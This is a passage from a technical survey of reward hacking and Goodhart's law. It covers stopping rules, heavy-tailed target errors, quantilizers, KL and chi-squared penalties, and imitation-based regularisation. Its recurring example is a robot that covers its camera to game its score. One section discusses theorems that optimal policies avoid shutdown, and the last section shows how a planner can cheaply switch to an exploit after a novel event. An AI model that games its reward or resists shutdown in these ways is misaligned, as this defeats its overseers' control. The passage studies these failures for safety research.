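*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that, across all policies, including randomised ones, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one is trivial, meaning it ranks all policies equal. Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. When two non-constant rewards point in different directions, such a change always exists, because the set of all policies has room to move in the required direction. This argument fails for a finite list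 of policies, which leaves no room for small moves in every direction, so a harmless substitute reward can exist there. Even where the theorem applies, the reversal it guarantees may be tiny.

An optimiser's effect on the true reward depends on its path. Karwowski and colleagues consider steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises the target fastest. If the target is within 90 degrees of the true reward and the path starts inside the region, the first stretch raises both. When the path reaches a side of the region, it must turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In the effort example, this happens when the idle effort runs out. Each later turn could also lower the true reward, and each new stretch gains less target score per unit of distance, so harm becomes more likely as the optimisation continues.

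They derive a stopping rule from this picture. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the target. If the path makes an angle φ with the target, it makes at most φ + θ with the true reward. The true reward can fall only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which means cos φ < sin θ. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert d^{\pi_{i+1}}-d^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert \hat R\rVert$$

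where R̂ is the part of the target reward that affects the ranking of policies. (The pseudocode in the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

The same reasoning works on the plane of cleaning and care. The target is c, which increases by 1 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.71 along the edge where c + v = 10. The true objective c + 3v is about 72 degrees away. Since 0.71 is less than sin 72°, which is 0.95, the rule stops on reaching the edge, with a true score of 16, the highest on that path. If the designer allows for 72 degrees but the true objective is 2c + v, only 27 degrees away, the rule still stops there, with a true score of 17, although continuing would have reached 20.

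Their simulations used random rewards in small grid worlds, random decision processes and trees, and varied how strongly the policy favoured high-scoring actions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but its caution lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% is a frequency among randomly generated rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed target goes wrong, though researchers have measured curves of the same shape in language models. The rule also needs a correct bound on θ. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may allow as much harm as having no rule.

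### Why the tails of the error matter

An audit usually measures the typical size of a target's error, but a planner that picks the highest-scoring of very many plans is more exposed to the rare large errors in the tail of the distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the case where the target equals the true value plus an independent error.

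How many times more likely the planner is to accept a good plan than a bad one explains most of their results. Suppose the good plan has true value 1, the bad plan has true value 0, and the planner accepts only plans that score at least m. The good plan passes if its error is at least m − 1, and the bad plan passes if its error is at least m. The power-law error in this table exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1.

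| Required score m | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, mean 1 | Power-law error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2,057 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

With normal errors, raising the bar increasingly favours the good plan. With exponential errors, the advantage stays constant, so beyond some point raising the bar further doesn't help. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears, because a plan with a huge error passes regardless of its true value.

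El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. If true values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, the average true value of the selected plans rises, peaks and then falls back to the average of all plans as selection gets stricter. Among the top-scoring plans, the correlation between target and truth can get as low as about −1/2. If both true values and errors follow power laws, the target is an excellent guide at the top when the errors have a sufficiently thinner tail than the true values, and misleading when they have a much thicker one.

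They also give a rough rule for bounded true values and power-law errors, which is that selection should be no stricter than the top fraction ε, where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true values. Even a correlation of 0.99 between target and truth gives an ε of 0.14, which allows only selecting roughly the best of seven plans. Safely taking the top 1% would need a correlation of about 0.99995.

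Errors are rarely independent of the true value. A target typically works well in the situations its designer had in mind and badly in others. The camera target, for example, has an error of zero for every cleaning plan and 34 for covering. Independent error also can't explain how a planner ends up doing worse than a benign default policy, though it can waste a search or the later part of it. If errors are independent, a plan with a higher true value is at least as likely to pass any bar as a worse plan, because it needs a smaller error to do so. The plans that pass are therefore never worse on average than the default policy's plans.

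For harder search to do harm, the error has to depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a thicker tail for worse plans. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected plans falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance at each true value would not reveal the problem.

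They also simulate a more natural dependence, in which a recommender adjusts its content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has recently seen, and the target underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, target scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest target score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539.

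*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise the results: optimisation stays useful when the true objective has the heavier tail, and gets worse as the error's tail gets heavier. They argue that the strong form of the law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in the many directions that a target doesn't constrain, and nobody can measure the error's tail in advance. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation.

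Uncertainty about the tail is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. The theorems also apply in the limit of arbitrarily strict selection, but a planner with 256 proposals will usually meet only errors common enough to appear among that many. Heavy tails also matter for the remedies, because they can make a KL penalty ineffective.

### When deeper search makes worse choices

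Increasing the lookahead depth lets errors build up in a different way. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied what is now known as game-tree *pathology*, in which searching deeper makes a program's judgements less reliable under some simple assumptions.

A small calculation shows how searching harder can do harm. Every position in a two-player game offers two moves, and a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent. Each position at the search limit is independently a win with probability of about 62%, which keeps the expected share of wins the same at every level. The program misjudges a random 10% of the positions it evaluates, regardless of their depth, and works backward from these evaluations to judge the current position.

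| Lookahead depth | Chance of misjudging the current position |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 19.3% |

Search creates more opportunities for error because the optimizer's curse recurs at each level of the tree. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, and misjudging either one makes the lost position look like a win.

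Chess programs play better when they search deeper, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for chess. Nau pointed out that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. Pearl pointed to games that end early on some branches, where the result is exact rather than estimated. Evaluations also tend to be more accurate near the end of a game. The pathology is therefore a concern when errors in the leaf values are independent and don't get smaller deeper in the tree.

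In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Nan Jiang and colleagues found a related effect in planning with a learned dynamics model. Their planner knows the reward but estimates the transitions from limited data, and it may plan with a smaller discount factor γ than the one used to evaluate it. Their bound on the loss has one term for ignoring the future, which shrinks as γ grows, and one for errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. With little data, a smaller γ, and so a shorter planning horizon, can therefore be better even though the designer cares about the long run.

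They explain this as overfitting. When γ is zero, the planner takes the best immediate reward, so errors in the model can't change its choice. As γ increases, more policies could be optimal under some version of the model, so a modelling error is more likely to make the planner choose a poor one.

Their argument assumes a correct reward, but a lower discount factor can also protect against a wrong one. If the camera robot plans over an unlimited future, cleaning is worth 1/(1 − γ) and covering is worth 2γ³/(1 − γ). Covering is worth more only if γ exceeds about 0.794. The discount applies to the leaf value too, so a robot with a lower γ keeps cleaning at any search depth, even with a perfect leaf value. A depth cap alone did not give that protection. However, the robot with a lower γ would also turn down a real improvement that took three steps and then doubled its cleaning speed.

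Short-sightedness gave little protection on average in the random decision processes that Karwowski and colleagues tested. Agents with a lower γ lost less true reward to over-optimisation, but the correlation was only 0.07. On a scale where the full range of true return is 1, the fitted line puts the average loss at 0.003 for γ near zero and 0.010 for γ near one. The camera robot is much more sensitive to γ because exploiting its flaw means giving up reward at first for a permanent gain.

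### Keeping options open

The results so far don't show how a far-sighted planner will behave when its target is wrong. Alexander Turner and co-authors partly answer this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They show that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep more options open.

Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off for good or go into a hallway, from which it can settle permanently in one of three rooms. The off state, the hallway and each room have rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, only the permanent states matter, and each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. Avoiding the switch is therefore optimal for three quarters of reward functions. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%. If γ is zero, the robot compares only the off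 state with the hallway, and the share is one half.

The proof doesn't assume any particular distribution. If a reward function makes being off the best outcome, swapping the off state's reward with that of one of the rooms gives a reward function under which the robot should stay on. There are three rooms to swap with, so each reward function that favours shutdown has three counterparts that don't. If a planner's default policy accepts being switched off, a far-sighted search for an arbitrary target will therefore usually override that behaviour.

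Maier and colleagues cite the theorem as formal support for their argument that strong optimisation leads to loss of control. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad, and Rhys Southan and co-authors, who dispute such conclusions. There are several reasons not to read the theorem as a prediction about trained agents.

"Most reward functions" refers to a count of possible reward functions, and designers don't choose theirs at random. A target that rewards the robot for complying with a shutdown request is only one of many, but a developer may choose that one. The count would apply to real systems only if mistakes in targets were spread over the possible rewards in a similar way, and the theorem doesn't show that.

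The count also depends on how the model divides up the world. If being switched off in five different places counts as five separate permanent states, all of which the robot can reach, the far-sighted robot prefers some form of shutdown for five eighths of reward functions. The theorem's "power" also covers both staying on to reach a preferred room and taking control of something, which are very different.

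The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which training rarely produces. Maier and colleagues themselves argue that a trained model almost surely fails to optimise its training objective, because data, model capacity and computation are limited. The theorem therefore applies less directly to the systems they worry about. To connect the two, they separately claim that training favours behaviours which keep a system running and increase its resources. That claim needs evidence from actual training. The theorem applies more directly to an explicit planner with an accurate model and a long horizon, because such a planner comes close to optimal behaviour for whatever target it has.

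## What staying close to the default policy guarantees

A designer who can't correct the search target can still limit how far the planner moves from the default policy. How much protection this gives depends on how the limit measures distance. We assume for now that the designer trusts the default policy and knows the exact probability it gives every plan. This is never quite true of a policy learned by imitation. p₀(a) is the probability that the default policy chooses a, where a can be a single action or a whole plan.

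### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to a maximising agent. A quantilizer ranks the default policy's actions by target score and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's summary of her work, *New paper*, suggests a default policy made up of the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

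An action inside the top fraction gets probability p₀(a)/q, an action below it gets zero, and an action on the boundary gets the remaining probability. When q = 1, the quantilizer is the default policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions the default policy might take.

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be any harm that the target leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is, because p(a) never exceeds p₀(a)/q, and so

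$$\mathbb{E}_p[c]=\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{p_0(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[c]$$

The expected cost is at most 10 times the default policy's for q = 0.1, and at most 100 times for q = 0.01.

The camera robot's default policy usually cleans, for 10 or 20 points, but covers the camera once in a thousand runs. Covering the camera scores 34 points but is really worth 0, so its hidden cost is 34, and the default policy's expected cost is 0.034 per run.

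| Fraction q | Probability of covering | Average target score | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (default policy) | 0.1% | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 21.4 | 18.0 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 34.0 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, covering becomes ten times as likely and the expected cost rises to 0.34, exactly the limit. The true return of 19.8 is still higher than the best that softmax weights reach at any temperature, about 18.3. A designer who knew only that the default policy's expected cost was at most 0.034 could subtract 0.034/q from the average target score to get a guaranteed minimum for the true return. This minimum equals the true return in every case in the table.

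No rule that guarantees the same limit on expected cost can have a higher average score on the target than a quantilizer. If a rule chooses some action more than 1/q times as often as the default policy does, and all the hidden cost falls on that action, its expected cost is more than 1/q times the default's, which breaks the limit. So a rule that keeps the limit for every possible cost must keep p(a), its probability of choosing action a, at or below p₀(a)/q for every action, where p₀(a) is the default policy's probability. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within those caps by filling the best-ranked actions up to their caps until the probability runs out.

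Best-of-10 has the same cap, because it can choose an action only if that action appears among the ten draws, and the chance of that is at most ten times the action's default probability. But its choice is on average at the 91st percentile of the default policy's target scores, compared with the 95th for the 0.1-quantilizer.

The limit also covers indirect routes to harm. An agent that accepts any action above a fixed score might build a maximiser to do the job, because that would certainly reach the score. A 0.1-quantilizer builds one at most ten times as often as the default policy would. But this guarantee is relative to the default policy. If the default policy causes a serious accident in one run in 10,000, the quantilizer may cause one in 1,000.

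All of this assumes that the target never underrates an action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens when it can. Suppose the designer knows that the default policy's true return falls short of its target score by at most k on average. If no action is better than its score, then bad actions must be rare or mild. If some actions can be better than their scores by up to b, hidden benefits may be masking hidden losses in that average, and the quantilizer may keep the losses and drop the benefits. Its guaranteed true return is then

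$$\mathbb{E}_p[\hat J]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

With q = 0.1 and b = 5, the last term is 45, and the camera robot's guarantee drops from 19.8 to about −25. With no limit on b, only exact imitation of the default policy has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit and hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, never from quantilizing. MIRI lists a related weakness of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very good or very bad.

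### Many decisions in a row

A robot wipes a ten-key pad by pressing one key at a time, and one sequence of ten presses opens a door that should stay shut. The default policy presses keys at random, so it enters the code once in 10 billion tries. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans enters the code at most once in a billion tries.

Suppose the robot quantilizes each press separately, and its target happens to rank the code's next key highest every time. The top tenth of ten equally likely keys is a single key, so the robot enters the code on every try. Each press stays within its factor of 10, but together the ten presses multiply the plan's probability by 10¹⁰. Keeping the overall factor to 10 would require a q of about 0.79 for each press, so the robot could discard only the worst fifth of its options each time.

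A controller that picks from the top tenth of whole plans but replans after each action makes a separate choice at each step, so the factor can compound there too.

The compounding is dangerous when costs depend on a combination of presses. If the choices don't affect one another and each press has its own cost regardless of the other presses, the expected cost of each press rises by at most a factor of 10, and so does the sum.

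A version of the quantilizer for Markov decision processes takes a position between these two cases. It assumes that each state carries an unknown penalty and that penalties add up over time. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of discounted time that a policy π spends in state s, and $d_0(s)$ the default policy's share. The expected penalty can then grow by at most the largest ratio between the two, so the agent maximises

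$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\hat r(s)-\eta\,\max_s\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_0(s)}$$

where η is a limit on the default policy's expected penalty. If the default robot spends one step in a thousand with its camera covered, an agent held to a ratio of 10 spends at most one in a hundred that way, however many decisions it makes. The best such policy may have to choose at random, but it needs no memory of earlier states, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time. There is usually no top fraction to sample from, because the dynamics restrict which mixtures of states a policy can produce. The state description also has to contain whatever causes the harm. In the keypad case, a penalty on states covers the code only if the state records the last ten presses.

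The same kind of randomness can help an agent that has no trusted default policy but knows that its reward signal is mostly sound. Suppose there are n states, the agent can go to any of them and stay there, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward reading is wrong in at most m states. An agent that settles wherever the reading is highest may end up in one of those and earn nothing. Let it choose at random among all states with a reading of at least δ instead, and assume that there are at least (1 − δ)n of these. At most m of them are corrupt, so its average true reward is at least

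$$\delta\left(1-\frac{m}{(1-\delta)\,n}\right)$$

If m of the n states are corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/n), which guarantees an average reward of at least (1 − √(m/n))². With one corrupt state in a thousand, the agent picks from at least 32 states and receives an average reward of at least 0.94. It has to randomise over states rather than actions, because if most actions lead to the corrupt state, a random action usually ends there. The guarantee is much weaker when the agent can't stay in one good state and has to travel between several, as is the case in most environments.

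### Carey's tests

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty targets. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach a finish line quickly, but the target rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the target rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the target is the game's own score, while the true objective is that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. The default policy came from human play, recorded over 901 episodes of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Each quantilizer learned by imitating only the episodes with the highest target scores.

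In all three tasks, the agents Carey trained to maximise the target scored well on it but badly on the true objective. Every quantilizer did better on the true objective than those agents. In Hopper, imitating the top 1% of episodes also worked substantially better than plain imitation of all episodes, but imitating larger fractions made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, even though Video Pinball was the only task where the theory offers a guarantee.

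A shortage of data is one likely reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games. The theorem applies only to an exact quantilizer. The tests are decent evidence that filtered imitation avoids an exploit that a maximiser finds, but weak evidence that it improves on a default policy that already works.

### KL penalties

Training for language models usually limits distance with a KL penalty, which charges for the average movement and doesn't cap any single action. The solution is the softmax rule again, which statisticians call *exponential tilting*:

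$$p(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\hat J(a)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{\hat J/\lambda}\big]}$$

Among all policies with the same KL divergence or less, the tilted one has the highest average target score.

A small KL divergence from the default policy limits the damage when the true return has a limited range. If the true return always lies within a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality implies that it can fall by at most B√(KL/2) on average. For a robot whose true return lies between 0 and 20, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows an average fall of at most 2. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for which the formula allows a fall of more than 20 and so guarantees nothing.

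A limit on KL divergence only weakly constrains rare plans, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the increase in a plan's probability. Raising that probability from a tiny ε to p adds roughly p ln(p/ε). Under a limit of 2.3 nats, a policy can raise a plan's probability from one in a thousand to 43%, whereas the 0.1-quantilizer can raise it only to 1%.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the default policy's target scores are heavy-tailed, then for any score M and any ε > 0, some policy within ε nats of the default policy has an average target score above M.

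The proof builds such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of plans scoring above t to C/t for some constant C, keeping their relative proportions. Scale everything else down slightly. The plans above t contribute at least (C/t) × t = C to the average score. If T(t) is the default policy's chance of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{C}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{T(t)}$$

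For a heavy tail, ln(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows this for C = 100 and scores that exceed any x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x³.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Average target score | KL divergence in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| default policy | – | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 run in 100 | about 150 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 run in 10,000 | about 150 | 0.003 |
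| 100,000,000 | 1 run in a million | about 150 | 0.00004 |

A 0.1-quantilizer with the same scores averages only 3.2. If C also grows, but more slowly than t, the average score rises without limit while the divergence still goes to zero.

If the true return always lies between 0 and 1, a policy that changes its behaviour in one run in 10,000 can change the average true return by at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any light-tailed true return, this change also shrinks to zero in the limit. There, the policy does no better than the default policy despite its enormous score, but also no worse, which is a milder result than "catastrophic" suggests. Real harm at tiny KL divergence is possible if the true losses have a heavy tail under the default policy, because the same construction then works on the losses.

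The theorem applies to language models too, since the score there depends only on the finished text. But it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. When scores are heavy-tailed, the average in the denominator of the tilted solution is infinite at every temperature, so the penalised objective has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would then increase both the score and the divergence without limit. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Once the average score is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can free up some of its divergence for this by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

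Thin tails are much safer if the error is independent of the true return. The weight $e^{\hat J/\lambda}$ then splits into a factor for the true return and a factor for the error, so the policy favours truly better plans exactly as strongly as it would without error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a weaker penalty can raise an unbounded true return without limit whenever both parts are light-tailed. This is right for normal errors but too general, because their definition of light tails includes exponential ones. With exponential errors of mean 1 and normally distributed true returns of standard deviation 1, the tilted solution exists only at temperatures above 1, and the gain in true return never exceeds 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that the exponential is the borderline case.

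Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B, looked roughly normally distributed across 16,000 replies from a small chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its replies would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, whereas the exploits in the theorem gain high reward with little divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the scores are only indirect evidence of how the errors are distributed.

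Other researchers have nevertheless seen true quality fall when they optimised reward models hard. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between a reward model's error and a plan's true value. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every true value and has thin tails, but only plans with true value between −1 and 1 have any error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from those plans, so the selected plans' true value can't go above 1 however strict the selection.

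Putting an upper limit on the target rules out the heavy-tailed construction, but a trading program with capped rewards then gets the same reward however far a gain or loss exceeds the cap.

### Chi-squared penalties

The *chi-squared divergence* charges for the square of the increase. If w = p/p₀ is the factor by which a policy raises a plan's probability, then

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(w-1)^2\big],\qquad s(p)=\sqrt{\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_0)}$$

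and s is the distance moved. A 0.1-quantilizer has w = 10 on a tenth of the plans, which gives s = 3. The next table gives each method the same budget as that quantilizer and shows how far it could raise a single rare plan.

| Default probability | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Chi-squared, s = 3 | KL, 2.3 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a thousand | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
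| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 13% |

In the heavy-tail construction, the policy that exceeds the threshold once in 10,000 runs has a KL divergence of 0.003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion.

Bakshi and Bose use this distance to work out what a planner can promise when the designer knows only the typical size of the target's error. For a fixed state, let p₀ give equal weight to each of N proposals. Let e = Ĵ − J be the target's error on a plan and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of e across the proposals. Write Δ̂ for the gain in average target score over p₀ and Δ for the gain in average true return. Their first lemma is

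$$|\Delta(p)-\hat\Delta(p)|\;\le\;\sigma_e\,s(p)$$

so the apparent gain is off by at most the spread of the error times the distance moved. The proof takes one line. The difference Δ̂ − Δ equals the average of (w − 1)(e − ē) under p₀, where ē is the average error, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such an average is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The bound is exact when the target overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the planner gives it. An error that all proposals share has no effect, since it doesn't change their ranking.

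If the designer knows only that $\sigma_e$ is at most σ, the largest true gain the planner can guarantee is Δ̂(p) − σs(p). By the same inequality, the apparent gain Δ̂(p) is at most s(p) times the standard deviation of the target scores, so no choice of weights guarantees a gain once σ reaches that standard deviation.

When σ is smaller, the best guarantee comes from weights that increase in a straight line with the score:

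$$w=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\hat J-c}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad \lambda\,s(p)=\sigma$$

where c is now a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second equation is a stopping rule. As the temperature falls, the guarantee rises until λs has dropped to σ, and then it declines. The planner can compute λs from its own weights, so it needs only an estimate of σ.

For the camera robot, with σ set to the actual spread of its error, the rule stops at a temperature of 0.98. The planner then never cleans at half speed, and it covers the camera with probability 1.6%. True return rises from 15.0 to 19.7, a gain of 4.7, compared with a guaranteed gain of 4.0. With exponential weights at a temperature of 1, the planner covered the camera 99.96% of the time. Covering the camera scores 14 points more than proper cleaning, which multiplies its relative weight by e¹⁴ (over a million) under the exponential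 rule but only by about 8 under the linear one.

Very hard exponential search in effect picks the best of N proposals, for which s = √(N − 1). The guaranteed gain is the best plan's lead over the average score, minus σ√(N − 1). If scores are normally distributed, the lead grows only like √(2 ln N), so the guarantee eventually falls without limit as N grows. The table uses scores with standard deviation 1 and σ = 0.3.

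| Number of proposals N | Typical lead of the best plan | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 2.4 | about 0 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 4.8 | −2.0 |

The last row assumes that one plan in 256 has nearly all of the error and also the highest score. Errors spread evenly over the proposals would do far less damage, and errors with thin enough tails allow a bound that grows only with √KL. But the pessimistic case matters for a flaw like the camera, where the target's scores are accurate for almost every plan and badly wrong for the one ranked first.

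Bakshi and Bose build on two papers about language models by Huang and co-authors. One showed that chi-squared regularisation gives guarantees that KL regularisation can't, and the other analysed best-of-N sampling with a cautious selection rule. Bakshi and Bose's lemma tightens the bound used there so that it is zero when the planner doesn't move away from the default policy, and their theorem turns the bound into a temperature that a robot's planner can check while it runs.

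The guarantee covers the choice among proposals in one state. A robot that replans at every step loses nothing from any of these choices if σ is large enough in every state it visits, but that alone doesn't guarantee its total return. The designer also has to obtain a value for σ. For a reward model linear in known features, Bakshi and Bose show that the number of preference labels needed before any gain is certain grows in proportion to how much more widely the proposals vary than the labelled behaviour did. If the error has an infinite standard deviation, as it can with very heavy tails, the bound guarantees nothing.

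### A default policy that never does the useful thing

A quantilizer gives probability zero to any action that has probability zero under the default policy, whatever q is. Both divergences are infinite for a policy that gives such an action any positive probability, even one in a billion. In a continuous action space, every single action has default probability zero, so the divergences are infinite for a planner that always settles on one best action. Carey points out that such a planner has no guarantee even if its score includes a bonus for resembling the demonstrations.

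Rare useful plans are nearly as hard to reach. Suppose the default policy finds an excellent cleaning route once in a million runs. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000 runs. To take it half the time, the quantilizer needs a q of 0.000002 or less. At 0.000002, the expected harm from everything else it does can be up to 500,000 times the default policy's. The same factor applies to the excellent route and to covering the camera, because distance from the default policy doesn't depend on whether a plan is useful or harmful.

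A looser penalty lets rare plans through more easily, whether they are good or bad. A designer can instead widen the default policy, for example by adding demonstrations of the new route so that it comes up once in a hundred runs. A 0.02-quantilizer can then take that route half the time, with an expected cost at most 50 times that of the widened policy. This bound is reassuring only if the designer trusts the added demonstrations as much as the original policy.

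## When the default policy is only a prediction of trusted behaviour

Designers rarely know the exact probabilities of a policy they trust. They usually have records of trusted people at work and a model trained on those records to predict what those people would do next. A limit on distance then keeps the planner close to the model's predictions, but the designer wants it close to what the people would actually do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the limit doesn't ensure this, and that a capable planner can exploit the differences between the predictions and the people's behaviour.

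### Closeness in the wrong direction

Here τ is the trusted person's policy, β is the imitation and π is the planner's policy. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly between two points is never longer than going through a third. If the person never covers the camera and the imitation covers it in one decision in a thousand, KL(τ‖β) is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is very good. A planner that copies the imitation has KL(π‖β) = 0. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the planner sometimes covers the camera and the person never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL(π‖τ) can be infinite however small the other two divergences are.

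Training on demonstrations controls only KL(τ‖β). For policies cloned by supervised learning, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a bound on this divergence that shrinks roughly as 1/N with N demonstrated episodes, apart from a smoothing term. The proof requires the cloned policy to give every action some minimum probability. Without that minimum, the divergence would be infinite if the person ever took an action to which the imitation gave zero probability. Putting a little probability on actions the person never takes increases the divergence very little, so a well-trained imitation can still give some probability to many actions that nobody demonstrated.

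More data reduces that leftover probability slowly. Take a simple estimator that starts with a uniform prior over the probability that the person covers the camera. After n decisions without any covering, it puts the probability at 1/(n + 2). A planner that covers the camera for certain then incurs a penalty of ln(n + 2) nats, which is 6.9 after a thousand decisions and 13.8 after a million. In a situation that nobody demonstrated, n is zero and the penalty is only 0.7 nats.

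### The price of switching after something new

Theorem 1 in Cohen and colleagues concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal imitator that no computer can run exactly. This method considers every program that could have produced the record and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Shorter programs therefore start with more weight, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. The method then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the record.

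Suppose one program predicts that the person always cleans. Another, 20 bits longer, predicts that the person cleans until the first power cut and covers the camera after that. The longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's prior weight. The two make identical predictions until the power fails, so even a million hours of recorded cleaning do not change the ratio of their weights. At the first power cut, the planner can switch to covering the camera with a KL divergence of only 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats, from the default policy.

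The planner incurs that penalty only once. After the first covering action, only the longer program still fits, so the imitator now predicts covering and further covering adds no penalty. With a fixed default policy, a robot that had to keep holding a cloth over its lens was penalized at every step. An imitator that updates on the planner's own actions doesn't give this protection.

For the general case, let U be the search target, E an event that has never happened, and K(·) the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. Take any program ν in the imitator's mixture and build a double, ν′. The double behaves like ν until E happens. It then searches for a policy whose expected target score exceeds v, and follows that policy. The threshold v can be any number below the best achievable score. The extra code takes at most

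$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

bits, where ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history h. The search uses the product v ξ(h) to recognise when it has found a good enough policy. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

The double has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of ν. Data from before E can't change that ratio, since the two have predicted the same things. Every program in the mixture has such a double, so when E happens, the doubles together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight, and all of them follow the same near-optimal policy π*. For every sequence of actions a,

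$$\xi(a)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\xi(a)}\right]\le\Delta\ln 2$$

in nats. (The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a bound about twice as loose.)

The result depends on search being short to describe. A plan for evading an overseer may be very intricate, but "look for whatever scores highest" is a short program, and so is a target that adds up rewards. The product v ξ(h) can also be specified briefly because v can be chosen freely. Giving the product's order of magnitude and about ten more bits is enough to bring v within 0.1% of the best score. The number of bits needed for the order of magnitude grows at most logarithmically with the length of the history.

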